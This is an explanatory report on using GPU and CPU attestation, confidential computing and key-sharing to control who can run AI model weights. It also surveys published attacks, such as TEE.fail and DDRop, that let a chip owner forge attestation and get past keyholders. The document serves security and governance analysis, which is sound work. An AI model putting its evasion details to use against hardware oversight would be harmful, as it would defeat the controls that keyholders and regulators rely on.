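Attestation becomes a form of control when someone withholds something the operator needs until the checks pass. Suppose a company wants to run another developer's model but has only an encrypted copy of the weights. Three keyholders each hold a share of the decryption key, and any two shares can reconstruct it. Each keyholder checks the reports from the CPU and the GPU, and sends its share to the protected virtual machine only if both pass. If two keyholders refuse, the company cannot run the model. This kind of multi-party authorization could probably be built with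 current chips.

Splitting the key to a model's weights among keyholders would not stop a company that already had the weights, or one that trained a new model from its own data, since the keyholders would have nothing useful to withhold. Once two keyholders had released their shares, the virtual machine could keep using the decrypted weights, and the keyholders could not take the key back. To restrict all use of a chip, they would have to withhold a license that the chip needs to work, and current Nvidia GPUs do not require one.

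Attestation can show that 20,000 registered GPUs run approved firmware, but it cannot show that the company has no others. The company could present the registered chips for every check and keep others at a site unknown to inspectors. Finding those would require chip sales records and physical inspections.

The keyholders would also all depend on Nvidia, whose root certificate anchors the chain. Nvidia, or someone who stole its signing keys, could issue a certificate for a software imitation of a GPU, and all three keyholders would accept the imitation as genuine. Nvidia could also revoke a real GPU's certificate. The chip would keep running but fail the standard checks, and any keyholder who relied on them would stop approving it.

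Keyholders could reduce this dependence on Nvidia without new hardware. When the GPUs arrived, the keyholders could record each one's public key and issue their own certificate for it. They would then reject any later device that had only Nvidia's certificate, and could ignore a revocation they thought improper. They could also keep their own list of approved firmware measurements and add to it only after reviewing the new firmware, though Nvidia would have to show them the code. They would still have to trust that Nvidia had put each private key in exactly one chip and built that chip to measure its firmware correctly.

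## Confidential computing on Nvidia GPUs and whom it protects

Attestation lets a customer check what firmware a rented GPU is running, but it does not stop the server's operator from reading the customer's data out of memory. Nvidia therefore gave the H100 a confidential computing mode, which hides a customer's programs and data from the operator while the GPU works on them. This does not restrict the GPU's owner, but outsiders who control something the owner needs can use the mode to set conditions.

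### One job on an H100

Suppose a hospital rents an H100 from a cloud company to run a language model on patient records. The hospital's software runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can share a physical server with others. Normally the hypervisor, the cloud company's program for managing virtual machines, can read everything inside them. In confidential mode, the job goes as follows.

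1. The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and starts a protected virtual machine. The server's CPU encrypts that machine's memory and keeps the hypervisor out of it. This takes an Intel CPU with a feature called TDX or an AMD CPU with one called SEV-SNP.
2. Nvidia's driver, running inside the protected machine, opens an encrypted session with the GPU. The two use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method of agreeing on a secret key even when someone else can read every message.
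3. The hospital checks the attestation reports and sets the GPU to its ready state.
4. The driver encrypts the model and the records and places them in a bounce buffer, a staging area in ordinary host memory. The GPU needs this area because it cannot reach into the protected machine's own memory. The operator can read the buffer but finds only encrypted data there.
5. The GPU copies the data from the buffer, decrypts it inside the chip and stores it in a protected region of GPU memory.
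6. The GPU runs the model on the decrypted data. Hardware firewalls keep the host and other GPUs from reading the protected region.
7. The results return through the bounce buffer, again in encrypted form. When the hospital has finished, the session keys disappear and a reset clears the GPU for the next customer.

The cipher in steps 4 and 5, AES-GCM with a 256-bit key, also guards against an operator who tampers with the data. Each message carries a tag computed from its contents and the key, so if the operator changes even one bit, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails. Both sides keep a counter that rises with every message and forms part of the encryption. If the operator records message 50 and sends it again when the GPU expects message 51, decryption fails too.

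Data center technicians often use a small management computer on the motherboard, which normally gives them control of the whole server. Nertney and Mandakolathur explained that in confidential mode this computer can get only general information about the GPU's health. The GPU also disables its debugging port and performance counters, because detailed records of its activity could reveal something about the customer's work.

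Nvidia does not try to stop sophisticated physical attacks or denial of service. The operator can cut the power or disconnect the network at any time, which stops the hospital's computation without exposing its secrets.

### Who chooses the mode

The H100 has three confidential computing settings: on, off and "devtools," which keeps the encryption but turns the performance counters back on for developers. Nertney's *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* (2023) explains that only a privileged command from the host can change the setting. A tenant inside a virtual machine can only read the current setting in the attestation report.

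Tenants who skip attestation risk using a GPU in devtools mode without knowing it. According to release notes from Nvidia (2025), a GPU in this mode starts with its ready state already set, so it accepts programs without any check. A tenant who ran attestation would see it fail.

When a hospital rents a GPU, the operator chooses the mode and the hospital decides whether to accept it. A company that owns and operates its GPUs makes both decisions.

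A newer product, Confidential Bare Metal, gives an AI developer a server that no other customer uses. Nvidia says the developer operates and verifies the machine, and the company that supplies it stays outside the protected area. Nvidia launched the product on October 21, 2026, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report.

### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

Hopper's protection works best for jobs that fit on one GPU. Blackwell and Rubin mainly extend it to the links between chips.

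| Feature | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks outside access to GPU memory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Encrypts GPU memory | No | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Encrypts NVLink traffic between GPUs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Direct encrypted access to the virtual machine's memory (TDISP/IDE) | No | Yes, with a compatible CPU and software | CPUs and GPUs use a different link, NVLink-C2C |
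| Largest protected group | 8 GPUs | 8 GPUs | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs |

Researchers differ on memory encryption. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Confidential LLM Inference* that the H100 does not encrypt its memory but the B100, a Blackwell model, does. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, also wrote that data in the B200's memory is encrypted, but they measured speed and did not test security.

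Nvidia's H100 does not encrypt its memory. It blocks access instead, and the memory sits in the same package as the processor, out of reach of common probing tools. According to Nvidia's release notes for Blackwell, the RTX PRO 6000, which has external memory chips, encrypts the data going to and from them. The B200 entry is worded almost identically but omits that statement. A passage by Nertney and Mandakolathur mentions keys for encrypting GPU memory, but it also covers Hopper, the H100's generation, so it doesn't establish that the B200 encrypts its memory. The B200 probably relies on blocked access, like the H100. An attacker would have to open the package to exploit the lack of encryption. This is an unlikely threat for a hospital, but a more serious one if the GPU's owner is the adversary.

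A protected virtual machine can use several Hopper GPUs only in an arrangement called Protected PCIe, which gives all eight GPUs in a server to a single customer. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not the NVLink traffic among the GPUs. It also can't change encryption keys during a job, so a customer who wants new keys has to restart the virtual machine.

Blackwell has hardware for encrypting NVLink traffic, but customers had to wait for the software to support it. Nvidia's white paper of August 2025 described protected groups of eight B200s, but according to the release notes from the same month, the software supported only one B200 per virtual machine. In the Nvidia forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later reported eight B200s working with full encryption on a newer driver. By July 2026, Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security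 That Won’t Slow You Down* listed NVLink encryption for both the B200 and the B300.

Two industry standards could make the bounce buffers unnecessary. TDISP lets a protected virtual machine accept a device such as a GPU into its trusted area, and IDE encrypts the PCIe connection in hardware. The GPU can then read and write the virtual machine's memory directly. The CPU has to support both standards, and any switch between the CPU and the GPU must let the encrypted traffic through. Nvidia advertises Blackwell as the first GPU capable of this, but Asad and Grunseid found in 2026 that the necessary support was not yet shipping for their B200 server.

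With Rubin, Nvidia extends the protected area to a full rack. It describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain that includes its GPUs, CPUs and the connections between them, and VentureBeat reported that the system encrypts every bus. Nvidia also says the system protects GPU memory, but does not say that the memory is encrypted. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that the system would become available in the second half of 2026. The largest training runs use many racks, so their data would still need separate protection on the network between racks.

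### What confidential mode costs

Confidential mode slows the delivery of data and commands to the GPU but barely slows its arithmetic, so the overall slowdown depends heavily on how often a job needs new data or commands.

Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, tested a B200 server with confidential computing on and off. Each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer with it on. The model Qwen3.5-9B needed about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5. Software can avoid most of this delay by bundling the commands. In a synthetic test, bundling cut the slowdown from a factor of 2.4 to 4%.

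*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested a much less favorable case. One H100 served three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters but held only one at a time, so it repeatedly loaded a new model through the encrypted path. Throughput was 45–70% higher with confidential mode off, so turning it on reduced throughput by 31–41%. The system answered 50% of requests within the 40-second limit with the mode on and 70% with it off.

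The table shows how much throughput each system lost when running models for users. It also lists the batch size (the number of simultaneous requests) where the study reported it for that result.

| Study | Hardware | Model | Simultaneous requests | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100 | Llama 2 7B | Varied | 4.4–7.5% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | 1 H100 | Three models, swapped | Varied | 31–41% |
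| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 16–64 | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200, improved software | Qwen2.5-72B | 1–32 | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 32 | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 32 | About 3% |
| Nvidia | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B | 4–256 | 1.0–7.5% |

The large loss for Qwen3-8B came from software that made the GPU wait after every step while the host collected the result. Moving that task to a separate process removed nearly all of the loss on a similar single-GPU system. Chrapek and colleagues found that larger batches and longer inputs reduced the overhead on the H100. On eight Blackwell B200s handling 32 simultaneous requests, the loss fell from 14% for answers of 256 tokens (short pieces of text) to the low single digits for answers of 2,048 tokens.

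Confidential computing slows training more, because the GPUs exchange much more data. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, encryption reduced NVLink bandwidth by about 10–18%. On eight B200s, each training step took 13% longer for a 41-billion-parameter model and 11% longer for a model of about 43 billion parameters that uses only part of its network at a time. When the researchers trained the 41-billion-parameter model in FP8, a less precise number format, the steps took 24% longer.

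These were all single servers. Large training runs normally use GPUDirect RDMA to move data between GPUs in different servers without passing through the CPUs, but Nvidia's release notes list it as incompatible with confidential computing. Chrapek and colleagues cited speeds of about 3 gigabytes per second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 for ordinary ones. A rule that required confidential mode would therefore cause little slowdown for most companies that run finished models, but it could make large training runs on Hopper or current Blackwell systems impractically slow.

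### Why the mode does not restrain an owner

Nvidia's confidential mode is meant to stop the host from reading or changing a customer's code and data, and to stop basic physical attacks on the connections. It is designed to protect the customer from the operator, and makes no provision for a regulator who worries about what the customer is computing.

| Situation | Who gets protection | Against whom |
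|---|---|---|
| A hospital rents a GPU | The hospital | The cloud operator and other tenants |
| An AI developer uses Confidential Bare Metal | The developer | The company that supplies the servers |
| A developer's model runs on a customer's own servers | The developer | The customer |
| A company trains its own model on its own GPUs | The company | Its administrators and intruders |
| The public fears what that company is training | Nobody | |

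An owner who wants to train a prohibited model can switch confidential mode off or leave it on. The GPU accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed, but it doesn't require customers' programs to be signed. Nvidia designed the mode to run existing programs with few or no changes, so it would run a prohibited training program too.

Confidential mode can make the owner's or tenant's work harder to inspect. Suppose a government asks cloud companies to report any tenant that appears to be training a very large model. Normally a cloud company could look into the tenant's virtual machine or read the GPU's performance counters, but confidential mode prevents both. The company still has power readings, network traffic and billing records, but these show much less clearly what the tenant is doing. With Confidential Bare Metal, the AI developer runs the machine itself, so the cloud company probably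 has even less to report.

A regulator might not want to give up this privacy, because many tenants have legitimate secrets and model weights are worth stealing. Inside an AI company, the mode can also make theft harder for an administrator acting alone, which is one of the dangers that multi-party control is supposed to address. But it does so only while the company's leaders keep it on, and it offers no protection if they are the ones planning to misuse the chips.

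### Making an optional mode a condition

An owner gains little by switching confidential computing off if outsiders release data, model weights or network access only to machines that pass attestation. Nvidia already supports this for model weights. In a design Nvidia describes, the weights arrive encrypted, and a service called a key broker sends the decryption key to the protected memory only after attestation succeeds. Dell and SpaceXAI use confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs to protect model weights on servers at customers' own sites. If they release the keys this way, a customer who turns the mode off keeps the hardware but cannot read the model. This restriction on owners serves a commercial purpose, so it does not have to be required by law.

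Several parties can share control of the key that decrypts a model's weights. Suppose a developer licenses a model to a bank that owns 800 Blackwell GPUs. The developer, a regulator and an auditor agree that any two of them may approve the model's use. The developer encrypts the weights with a key, in this example the number 42, and then splits the key using secret sharing.

To do this, the developer picks a random number, 17, and uses the line y = 42 + 17x. Each party receives one point on the line.

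| Party | x | Share (y) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 1 | 59 |
| Auditor | 2 | 76 |
| Developer | 3 | 93 |

Two points determine a line, so any two parties can combine their shares to find the line's value at x = 0, which is the key, 42. One share is not enough, because some line passes through that point for every possible key. A real key is far longer, and a real system uses arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, so that one share reveals nothing about the key.

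The bank then gets access as follows.

1. It puts the GPUs in confidential mode and starts a protected virtual machine with a program that all three parties have reviewed. The program answers questions but has no function for exporting or retraining the model.
2. The virtual machine creates a new key pair and includes the public key in its attestation report. Each party checks the reports from the CPU and the GPUs, including the mode and the identity of the program.
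3. The developer refuses, perhaps because of a contract dispute, but the regulator and the auditor approve. They encrypt their shares with the virtual machine's public key, so the bank can deliver the shares but cannot read them.
4. The program subtracts 59 from 76 to get 17, and then subtracts 17 from 59 to get 42. It decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPUs under the encryption of the GPU session.
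5. After ten million answers, the program erases the key and the weights and asks for approval again.

Step 5 lets the keyholders withdraw permission, which they couldn't do if they released the key without conditions on the software. The bank can't avoid the limit by restarting the machine, because a restart also erases the key. Turning off confidential mode requires a reset, which clears the weights from the GPU, and the next attestation would fail. All of this assumes that the CPU's protection holds, since the key and the counter are in the virtual machine's memory.

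This scheme restrains the bank but not the developer, which still has the unencrypted weights and can run them on its own GPUs in any mode. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model or steals an unencrypted copy can do the same. Multi-party control is aimed largely at powerful AI developers, who are the least likely to need anyone else to release a decryption key.

A developer would never have a readable copy of its model's weights if it trained the model inside protected machines, using an approved program that saves the weights only in encrypted form. But it would have to agree to these stricter terms before training begins and accept slower training. It could also use the same GPUs to train a second model outside the scheme.

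Network access has a similar limit. A cloud company can refuse to connect a tenant's machine until it passes attestation, and the tenant cannot get around this. But someone who owns the GPUs can buy switches and cables and connect them privately. Keyholders might persuade internet providers to cut off the building, which would stop the owner from offering a model to the public but would do little to stop a training run whose data was already inside.

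## Dependence on the host processor and what its failures cost

Nvidia's confidential computing mode relies on the host CPU to protect the virtual machine that uses the GPU. As Gu and colleagues pointed out, the virtual machine holds all the sensitive programs and data before they reach the GPU. It also holds the driver's copies of the session keys and usually runs the program that checks the GPU's attestation report. Someone who breaks into it can therefore take the customer's data without attacking the GPU. Between late 2024 and November 2026, researchers published at least ten attacks on the CPU features that are supposed to protect the virtual machine.

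### How the CPU protects a virtual machine

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains AMD's technology, in which a small security processor inside the CPU creates a different memory encryption key for each virtual machine. A hardware table records which virtual machine owns each block of memory, to stop the hypervisor from swapping one block for another. For attestation, the security processor hashes the virtual machine's initial contents and signs a report with a key derived from the chip's fuses. Intel's TDX has similar aims but relies on trusted firmware, the TDX module, to manage the protected memory.

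A keyholder who wants to know what a GPU is doing depends on a chain with four links:

1. Intel or AMD vouches for the CPU's attestation key.
2. The CPU signs a report on the software in the virtual machine.
3. That software requests the GPU's report and opens an encrypted session with the GPU.
4. Nvidia vouches for the GPU's attestation key.

The third link, between the CPU and the GPU, depends on software in the virtual machine. CENSUS, a security company, tested the chain on Google Cloud servers with Intel CPUs and H100s, using separate attestation services from Intel and Nvidia. The core checks worked as expected. But the GPU's report does not identify the CPU that the GPU is attached to, so a keyholder has to trust the virtual machine to have requested the report from the right GPU.

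### Attacks on the server's memory

The CPU keeps most of a virtual machine's data in separate memory modules, which anyone can reach by opening the server. In several recent attacks, researchers placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between the CPU and a memory module. They also controlled the server's software, as an operator would.

BadRAM, the first of the recent memory attacks, altered the configuration chip on a memory module and did not need an interposer. It mainly affected AMD's EPYC server processors, according to heise online. AMD added a check at start-up, and its attestation reports now show whether the check has finished. The same research team then built Battering RAM, which evades the check by interfering with memory only after the server has started. SecurityWeek reported that the chipmakers were unconcerned because the attack requires physical access. WireTap, from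 Georgia Tech and Purdue, targeted SGX, an older Intel technology that protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines.

These attacks all targeted DDR4, an older generation of server memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) extended them to the newer DDR5, but could only observe the memory traffic. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026) blocked some of the CPU's writes to DDR5 memory, leaving old data in place that still decrypts correctly. The CPU cannot detect this because its memory encryption lacks freshness, a guarantee that data is the latest version.

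On Intel TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues read a victim's protected memory and made a malicious virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) noted that they read the memory only in TDX's default mode. They could still forge the attestation in a stronger optional mode, called cryptographic integrity. The forgery is worse for keyholders than the memory access because they rely on attestation to decide what to approve.

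The table compares the five attacks. The cost figures come from SecurityWeek for BadRAM, KU Leuven for Battering RAM, Keysight (2025) for WireTap, and the researchers themselves for TEE.fail and DDRop.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Products affected | What failed | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | $10 | Mainly AMD SEV-SNP | Protection of memory | Software fixes |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Protection of memory | Little concern, because it needs physical access |
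| WireTap (2025) | Up to $1,000 | Intel SGX | Secrecy and attestation | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Secrecy; Intel attestation | Out of scope, no fix planned |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 in parts | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Integrity of memory; TDX attestation | Coordinated disclosure with the researchers |

Cost is no obstacle for a company with 20,000 GPUs. The company could put a DDRop interposer in each of its 2,500 eight-GPU servers for about $400,000 in parts, far less than it paid for the GPUs.

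### TEE.fail and the borrowed GPU

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues showed how a compromised CPU can defeat checks on a GPU. They exploited the CPU's deterministic memory encryption, which always produces the same encrypted result for the same data at the same address. Someone who watches the memory traffic can therefore recognize repeated values without decrypting them.

From these patterns, the researchers recovered an attestation key from an Intel server with the highest trust status, "UpToDate." They could then sign false TDX reports on any computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, put the time needed at about 15 minutes and said the researchers forged a report with nonsensical measurements that still passed Intel's checks at the highest level.

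The researchers then obtained a genuine attestation from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own. This let them run GPU programs without protection while the customer's checks of both the CPU and GPU passed.

On the GPU side, Nvidia's attestation report was accurate, but it described a GPU that wasn't running the customer's job. The researchers did not extract a GPU's fused key, forge Nvidia's signature or break into the memory of a GPU in confidential mode. Normally the protected virtual machine prevents this substitution, because its approved software queries the GPU that it uses. An attacker who can forge the CPU's report doesn't need to run that software.

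In the earlier example, a bank owns 800 GPUs and needs two of three keyholders to release the key to a model's weights. Suppose the bank forges a CPU report containing its own public key and the hash of the approved program, and adds a genuine report from one of its GPUs. The regulator and the auditor find both reports valid and send their shares of the key. The bank can then decrypt the weights, copy them to all 800 GPUs and ignore the limit of ten million answers, and the keyholders cannot take the weights back.

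Physical attacks are a concern here because the bank needs to deceive the keyholders only once. They are often less worrying when an attacker has to repeat them on thousands of chips.

Redirecting a connection can cause a similar problem. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into seven ways of tying an attestation report to an encrypted connection. None of the seven stopped attacks in which a customer verifies a legitimate server but sends data to a malicious one.

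### Attacks that need only software

Other attacks require no physical access or special equipment, only control of the server's software. Most of the recent ones target AMD.

Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026), in *StackWarp*, found that leaving on SMT, a feature that lets one CPU core handle two streams of work, could let a malicious host run its own code inside a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, misled AMD's security processor during start-up by redirecting traffic within the CPU. They could then read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware, in *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, reported that this attack had a 100% success rate.

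*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes a related way to make the security processor write values chosen by an attacker. *Mior* (2026), also from ETH Zurich, describes another way to achieve much the same results as Fabricked. *SKYFALL* describes how data from a protected virtual machine can leak through the CPU's cache, its small internal memory.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) records AMD's updates for StackWarp and Fabricked. The table's dates for Mior and Skyfall come from The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*.

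| Attack | AMD products affected | What failed | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp (January 2026) | Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Integrity | Firmware and microcode updates |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | EPYC | Secrecy, integrity and attestation | Firmware and microcode updates |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse (May 2026) | EPYC Milan | Attestation | Security brief on MilanLaunchy |
| Mior (November 2026) | EPYC | Secrecy, integrity and attestation | Firmware dated August; server update planned for December |
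| Skyfall (November 2026) | EPYC | Secrecy | Microcode dated August; server update planned for November |

AMD can fix many of these flaws, and keyholders can refuse to approve a server until its attestation report shows the fixed version. This works only if the owner cannot falsify the version number, so AMD gives each firmware version its own attestation key.

The chip starts with a secret seed and hashes it repeatedly, with more repetitions for older versions. With AMD's 256 possible version numbers, version 7 receives the result of 248 hashes and version 6 receives the result of 249. Someone who steals version 6's value can hash it further to get the values for versions 5 and below, but cannot feasibly reverse a hash to get version 7's.

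Shen and Qin defeated this system on Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. They recovered the original seed using software alone. AMD had stopped software from reading the fuses that hold the seed but had not properly stopped it from writing to them. With the seed, Shen and Qin could calculate the key for every firmware version, so a server running flawed old firmware could present itself as fully updated. Keyholders could respond by refusing all Milan processors, but owners would then have to replace them.

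Attackers can also exploit some weaknesses in Intel's TDX with software alone. AMD's *TDXRay* describes a tool that lets the host trace which parts of memory a TDX virtual machine uses. The trace can reveal something about the virtual machine's work without directly exposing the memory's contents. AMD considered the techniques already known and outside its own threat model.

### Why chipmakers exclude physical attacks

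Asad and colleagues described an odd division of trust in AMD's threat model. The company that owns the servers usually also runs the hypervisor. AMD's customers are supposed to distrust that company's software but trust the company not to tamper with the running hardware.

This makes some sense for a hospital that rents a server. A hacker or dishonest administrator might control the hypervisor from anywhere, while fewer people can open the server. The cloud company also has guards and a reputation to lose. AMD accordingly said in its bulletin on TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), that it had no plans for a fix.

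Stronger protection also reduces performance or capacity. Chuang and colleagues noted that Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers avoided deterministic encryption but covered at most 512 megabytes of memory. Server versions cover up to a terabyte, but Intel weakened the encryption to support that much.

The assumption fails if the owner is the adversary, because the guards and the technicians who replace memory modules work for the owner. De Meulemeester and colleagues also warned that someone could install an interposer during shipping, or that a government could compel access to a server. Keyholders from different countries would have to consider government compulsion even if they trusted the company.

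Researchers who build on GPU attestation often adopt the same exclusions. *PAL\*M* (2026), a proposal for proving properties of AI models using Intel TDX and an H100, treats memory interposers and physical GPU swapping as out of scope.

### How keyholders could respond

Keyholders could require owners to keep the servers at a guarded site. The guards would have to answer to the keyholders, since an owner could order its own staff to let a technician in. Chuang and colleagues reported that some blockchain projects now check whether a server is in a trusted cloud data center. This check helps against an unknown person with a server at home, but much less against the data center's owner.

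Tamper-evident enclosures could help inspectors find interposers. The enclosure would need to cover the memory slots, and a keyholder's representative would have to watch when technicians replaced a module. De Meulemeester and colleagues said that someone could install their interposer in minutes, so even occasional unsealed access would be risky. Inspectors who found a broken seal also could not recover model weights that the owner had already copied.

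A cheaper measure is for keyholders to accept reports only from known machines. Besides registering each GPU's key, they could record which CPU the GPU is paired with. They would then reject reports from a GPU in an unregistered computer, or from a CPU whose key had appeared somewhere unexpected. But an owner who attacked a registered CPU could still use its key to sign false reports and pair them with genuine reports from the registered GPUs.

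The most complete defense against the memory attacks is better encryption, which would make repeated data look different each time and let the CPU detect old or altered data. Chuang and colleagues called for more research on doing this for the large memories in servers. Intel told them that an update could not change the encryption hardware in existing CPUs. Any system that relies on today's servers will therefore also need physical security, probably for as long as those servers remain in use.

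### Nvidia's Vera CPU

Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems use Vera, a CPU that Nvidia designed, in place of an Intel or AMD processor. The driver and the customer's programs still run on a CPU, so these systems still depend on the host processor.

Getting the CPU and GPU from one supplier reduces the number of companies that must be trusted. With Vera, only Nvidia could undermine the key-release scheme by vouching for a false chip, whereas at present the CPU's maker could too. Nvidia could also record at the factory which CPUs and GPUs belong together and include this in a combined report, which would make it much harder for a computer to present an attestation from another computer's GPU as its own.

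But Nvidia, or a government able to compel it, could falsify every report in the chain, and keyholders would have no evidence from a second company to compare. They would also lose the option they now have of demanding servers with Intel processors after a serious flaw in AMD's, or the reverse.

It is too early to say whether Vera resists physical attacks better. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every bus, but the servers in the TEE.fail and DDRop experiments also encrypted their memory traffic. Outside researchers would need to test whether Vera's encryption hides when the same data is repeated and detects when memory returns old data.

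### What a GPU could enforce alone

Some forms of multi-party control need a trustworthy host CPU, and others could run entirely on the GPU.

| Function | Needs a protected host CPU? |
|---|---|
| Release model weights only to an approved program | Yes |
| Check which program is using the GPU | Yes |
| Limit the number of answers from a model | Yes |
| Prove the GPU's identity and firmware version | No |
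| Refuse firmware without an approved signature | No |
| Check keyholders' signatures on an operating license | No, but current GPUs lack this function |
| Count operations and stop when a license runs out | No, but current GPUs lack this function |

The first three depend on the CPU because the program and its counters are in the virtual machine. If keyholders want to approve particular workloads, a broken CPU can defeat them.

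An operating license can pass safely through a computer that the owner fully controls, because the owner cannot forge the keyholders' signatures. The owner would also gain little by using GPU A's attestation report to obtain a license for GPU B, because the license would name GPU A and GPU B would reject it.

The owner could still look for flaws in the GPU's firmware or attack the chip physically. Gu and colleagues considered physical attacks difficult on modern GPUs because the dense packaging makes probing likely to destroy the chip. An interposer for a server's memory modules is much easier to install, so keyholders would have good reason to put the license check in the GPU.

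## Caliptra, an open root of trust with two signers

A license check in an accelerator's firmware is only as safe as the rules for changing that firmware, and Nvidia's GPUs accept only firmware signed by Nvidia. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that can require two signatures, one from the company that makes the chip (the vendor) and one from the chip's owner. Companies build it into their own chips as a small block of circuits with its own processor, boot code and firmware.

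AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra at the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-center equipment. In December 2022 it joined CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation project for open hardware (CHIPS Alliance, 2022). Caliptra is meant for large data-center chips, including CPUs, GPUs and TPUs, according to the project's overview page (CHIPS Alliance, *Caliptra*).

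Anyone can use the design for free, but its four founding companies control its development. They settle major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, according to the slides in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). If each company has one vote, any three can overrule the fourth.

| Version | Year | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2024 | Device identity, measured boot, attestation, owner's signature |
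| 2.0 | 2025 | New post-quantum signatures, control of the whole chip's start-up |
| 2.1 | 2025 (planned date) | Post-quantum key exchange, key management for encrypted storage |
| 2.2 | 2026 (in progress) | USB connection for loading firmware, more extensive testing |

Version 2 made the second signature much more powerful. In version 1, Caliptra checks its own firmware but only records hashes of the chip's other firmware, and the vendor's circuits control whether that firmware runs. Version 2 still offers this arrangement, called passive mode, but adds a subsystem mode in which Caliptra approves the other firmware too. The subsystem includes a second small processor for the vendor's start-up tasks, a fuse controller and a way to receive firmware from elsewhere in the server.

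### From power-on to running firmware

The main specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, describes the start-up process for both modes. In subsystem mode it goes roughly as follows.

1. The hardware decrypts a secret seed stored in the chip's fuses. Caliptra's boot ROM, which nobody can change after manufacture, uses the result to derive the chip's identity keys.
2. Another computer in the server sends the firmware image. The boot ROM hashes the vendor's list of keys in the image and compares the result with a hash that the vendor burned into the fuses at the factory. It also checks that the vendor has not revoked the key in use.
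3. The boot ROM hashes the owner's public keys in the image and compares the result with the owner's hash, if the chip has one.
4. The boot ROM checks the vendor's and the owner's signatures on the image's header. The header contains a hash of a table of contents, which in turn contains a hash of each piece of firmware, so these signatures cover the whole image.
5. The boot ROM checks those hashes and compares the firmware's security number with the minimum stored in the fuses. If everything passes, it starts the firmware.
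6. Caliptra's firmware then checks the firmware for the rest of the chip against another signed list. As CHIPS Alliance's *SOC Manifest* describes, this list also carries keys and signatures from both the vendor and the owner.

In step 4, each party provides two signatures. One uses elliptic curves, a common method that a large quantum computer could break, and the other uses a post-quantum method meant to withstand such a computer. The boot ROM requires both signatures, so a forger would have to break both methods. Version 1 supported one post-quantum method, LMS, and version 2 added another, ML-DSA.

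The vendor can list up to four elliptic-curve keys and revoke any of them by setting a fuse. If one leaks, the vendor can switch to another without replacing the chip.

### Identity keys in layers

Caliptra derives its identity keys with DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), an industry standard in which each stage of start-up derives a new secret from the previous one. In simplified form:

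new secret = keyed hash(old secret, facts about the next stage)

The old secret serves as the key, so nobody can calculate the new secret without it. Each stage also signs a certificate for the next stage's public key.

| Identity key | What it adds | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Initial device key | The factory secret | Never |
| Local device key | A random number set by the owner | When the owner adds a new number |
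| First-stage firmware key | The first firmware's hash, debugging state and owner's key | When any of these changes |
| Main firmware key | The main firmware's hash | When the main firmware or an earlier layer changes |

The local device key protects against someone who copied the factory secret before delivery. When the chip arrives, the owner has the chip combine an outside value with its own random numbers and burn the result into fuses. The owner then registers the new local key and rejects any device that cannot use it. If keyholders did this themselves, they would no longer have to trust that the vendor had destroyed every copy of the factory secret. But they would need to supervise the registration closely, because a thief with that secret could try to register a false key. The chip has only two slots for these random numbers, so someone who buys it second-hand might find both full.

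Caliptra can also reveal that a chip temporarily ran different firmware. Suppose an operator updates a running chip from version A to version B, which has a serious flaw, and then to version C. An ordinary report would show only C. Caliptra also keeps a running hash, which it updates by hashing the old value together with the new firmware's hash. The sequence A, B, C gives a different value from A, C, and version B cannot erase the record that it ran. Turning off the power does erase that record, so keyholders would have to check the chip before each shutdown.

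### The vendor's and owner's signatures

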